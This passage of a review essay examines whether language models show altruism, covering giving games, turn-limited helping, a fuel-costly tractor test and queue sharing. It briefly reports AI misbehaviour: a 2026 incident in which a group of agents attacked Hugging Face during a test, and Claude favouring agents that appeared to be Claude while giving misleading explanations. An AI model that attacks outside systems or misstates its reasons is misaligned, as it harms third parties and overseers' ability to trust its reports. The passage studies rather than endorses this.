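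Comparing models with one another is safer because they all answered the same questions. Grok 4 Fast rated itself at 89% and chose the altruistic option 56% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself lower, at 81%, but chose that option more often, 85% of the time, so at least one of the two self-ratings is a poor guide to the model's choices. Andric recommends asking models to predict their own behaviour in the situations being tested, which would remove the problem of scale.

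Andric acknowledges another difficulty. He asked the models to advise a friend because they tend to hedge when they speak for themselves. If a model says the friend should help his neighbour, it is the friend who would give up his Saturday, not the model.

### Helping when resources run short

Giving up imaginary dollars may mean nothing to a model, so some researchers have instead used resources that it needs for a task. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), each agent had a fixed number of turns to finish a task and could use some of them to do another agent a favour. With 15 turns, agents did favours at a rate of 86%. The rate fell to 43% with eight turns and to zero with four, although they still completed 98% of their own tasks.

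When the researchers kept the limit at four turns but told the agents to help when possible, the rate of helping rose to 87%. The agents could therefore help within four turns, but with so few turns they did not do so unprompted.

Language models sometimes fail to help even when helping would take nothing from them. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents had information that others needed and could send it without losing anything. Some models reached about 80% of the best possible group result, but others stayed below 20%, partly because they withheld information or sent it late. A model that refuses to help when it would lose a lot may therefore have refused even if it had nothing to lose. In the experiment with turns, however, the same agents helped often when they had plenty, so scarcity is probably why they helped less at other times.

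Brazilek and colleagues varied how much fuel a model had to use to avoid driving a tractor over animals. Under the briefing that mentioned morality, Claude Sonnet 5 hit 17% of animals when avoiding them took one unit of fuel and 38.7% when it took eight. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose by only about four percentage points, and GPT-5 mini's did not clearly change. The farm also had rocks. Hitting one damaged the tractor and wasted ten units of fuel, and every model avoided at least 99% of them. Much like Johnson and Obradovich's solo test, this shows that the models respond to a loss that only they would bear.

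The sacrifice was small, however, because the tractors had more fuel than they needed and fuel was not listed in the briefing as something that would be scored. GPT-5.6 Terra killed three animals in 712 encounters and still brought in the largest harvest. The test is better evidence about the models that killed animals, since most of them could have spared the animals without losing much of the harvest.

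In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo tested five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) in situations where helping could disrupt a model's own work. In one situation, a model had jobs waiting on a shared computer that had just enough capacity to finish them before a deadline. A second agent arrived and could run nothing unless the model paused or cancelled some of its jobs. Grok was the most willing to give up places in the queue, followed by GPT.

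The models ranked quite differently when helping meant offering kind words. Grok almost never comforted a colleague who was struggling with a difficult proof or had received abusive comments, whereas Claude did so fairly often. A model gives up very little by writing a kind sentence, so the queue is the better test of altruism in the behavioural sense. Averaged over all seven situations, Claude showed what Cassel and colleagues call apparent welfare regard 38% of the time and the other models 27–32% of the time, but this average combines help that requires little sacrifice with help that requires more.

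They also varied how much the other agent seemed to need help. The tests with fruit pickers lacked this variation. Claude could continue its own task or abandon it to help a colleague. It kept working when the colleague expressed no distress or a moderate amount, and nearly always helped when the colleague wrote of being completely stuck and feeling like a failure. In another test, Claude monitored conversations between agents and could step in to stop abuse, but doing so left other conversations unchecked. The number left unchecked affected its choice in three of the six conversations. In those three, it always stepped in if the number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. Any harm from stepping in would fall on the agents in the unchecked conversations, so Claude was weighing some agents' interests against others' and giving up nothing itself.

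### Preference, imitation or wording

When a language model gives half its money to a stranger in an economic game, it may have a preference for the stranger's good, in the sense of a stable tendency to choose outcomes that are better for others. It may instead be reproducing what people write about such games. Or it may be responding to the wording of the question, and would have kept the money if the question had been phrased differently.

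Some models respond sensibly to the sacrifice required and the need, as Sonnet 5 did to fuel and Opus 4.8 did to distress. This is the best evidence that they have an altruistic preference, but the same models' behavior also changes easily with the briefing, which is the best evidence against one. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of animals when the briefing mentioned morality and 100% when it did not. Even with morality in the briefing, adding four points about how the tractor worked raised Sonnet 5's rate from about 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4% to 39%. Other text of the same length made no difference, so the longer prompt alone does not explain the increase. Someone who spares nearly every animal after a moral reminder and none without one has at most a weak preference for sparing them, even though people also behave better when reminded of their principles.

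Imitation is harder to rule out, because descriptions of these games are common in the text that models learn from. Most models give more than the roughly 28% we might expect if they copied what people do, but they could still be copying what people say is fair. One way to test for imitation is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes a bad one. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with twelve models that anyone can download. In his version of the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer still gets 40 points, and so should refuse anything lower. Only the one model trained to reason set its threshold for accepting offers correctly. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold.

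That test concerns self-interest, but it could easily be adapted to altruism by making each dollar a model gives away reduce the recipient's money by a dollar. A model that acts to benefit the recipient should then stop giving, while one that has learned to favor sharing may continue. Bin Tareaf's results suggest that many models would fail, though the models he tested were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and larger ones might do better.

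Some changes of wording also change the content of a prompt, and Bin Tareaf tested these separately from changes of form. Presenting the same information in another form, such as a table instead of a sentence, altered the models' behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing what the models were told, such as by calling one action "exploiting", altered it in 56 of 111. Most of the instability was therefore a response to meaning, but changes of form can also have large effects. One model cooperated 58 percentage points less often when the two options appeared in the opposite order, which no preference about other people's welfare could explain.

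A label can also matter when it gives a model information about the recipient. Cassel and colleagues let Claude share resources with another agent and varied the agent's name separately from the model behind it. Claude shared 51% of the time when GPT-5.5 appeared under the name Opus 4.8, and 15% of the time when Opus 4.8 appeared as GPT-5.5. It usually explained its choice as efficient in the first case and as a need to focus on its own task in the second. Any preference Claude has here is partly for agents that seem to be Claude, and its explanations are poor evidence of why it helped.

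Cassel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that concern for the other agent caused any of this help. A model might instead dislike text that sounds distressed, extend to other agents the helpfulness it learned towards users, or regard the other agent as part of itself. They raise the last possibility about a 2026 incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. The evaluation organisation METR found that some agents had risked their own task scores to try out techniques for the others' benefit. If each agent identified with the whole group, this apparent sacrifice promoted what it took to be its own interests. Cialdini raised a similar objection about helpers who feel at one with the person they help, but it is harder to dismiss here because the agents could be copies of the same model.

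### Can imaginary money be a cost?

When a language model is told "you have $10", the money is imaginary. People also answer questions about imaginary money, but they can draw on what they know they would do with real money. A model can't buy anything, and it often won't remember the game after the conversation. Johnson and Obradovich's tokens had a real price, but it is unclear what a model would gain from owning them.

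Imaginary money can serve as a payoff, as points do for a learning agent, if the model consistently takes more when nobody else is affected. The solo test is needed to tell whether a model that takes five dollars when it has to share has given anything up. If it takes ten when alone, it has given up five by the only measure available, but if it also takes five when alone, it has given up nothing.

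Turns, jobs and deadlines test a model's altruism better than money does, because a model that gives them up may fail at a task it was given. Even so, a machine with no stake of its own may not be able to lose anything. When Grok cancels its jobs, this delays whoever is waiting for the results.
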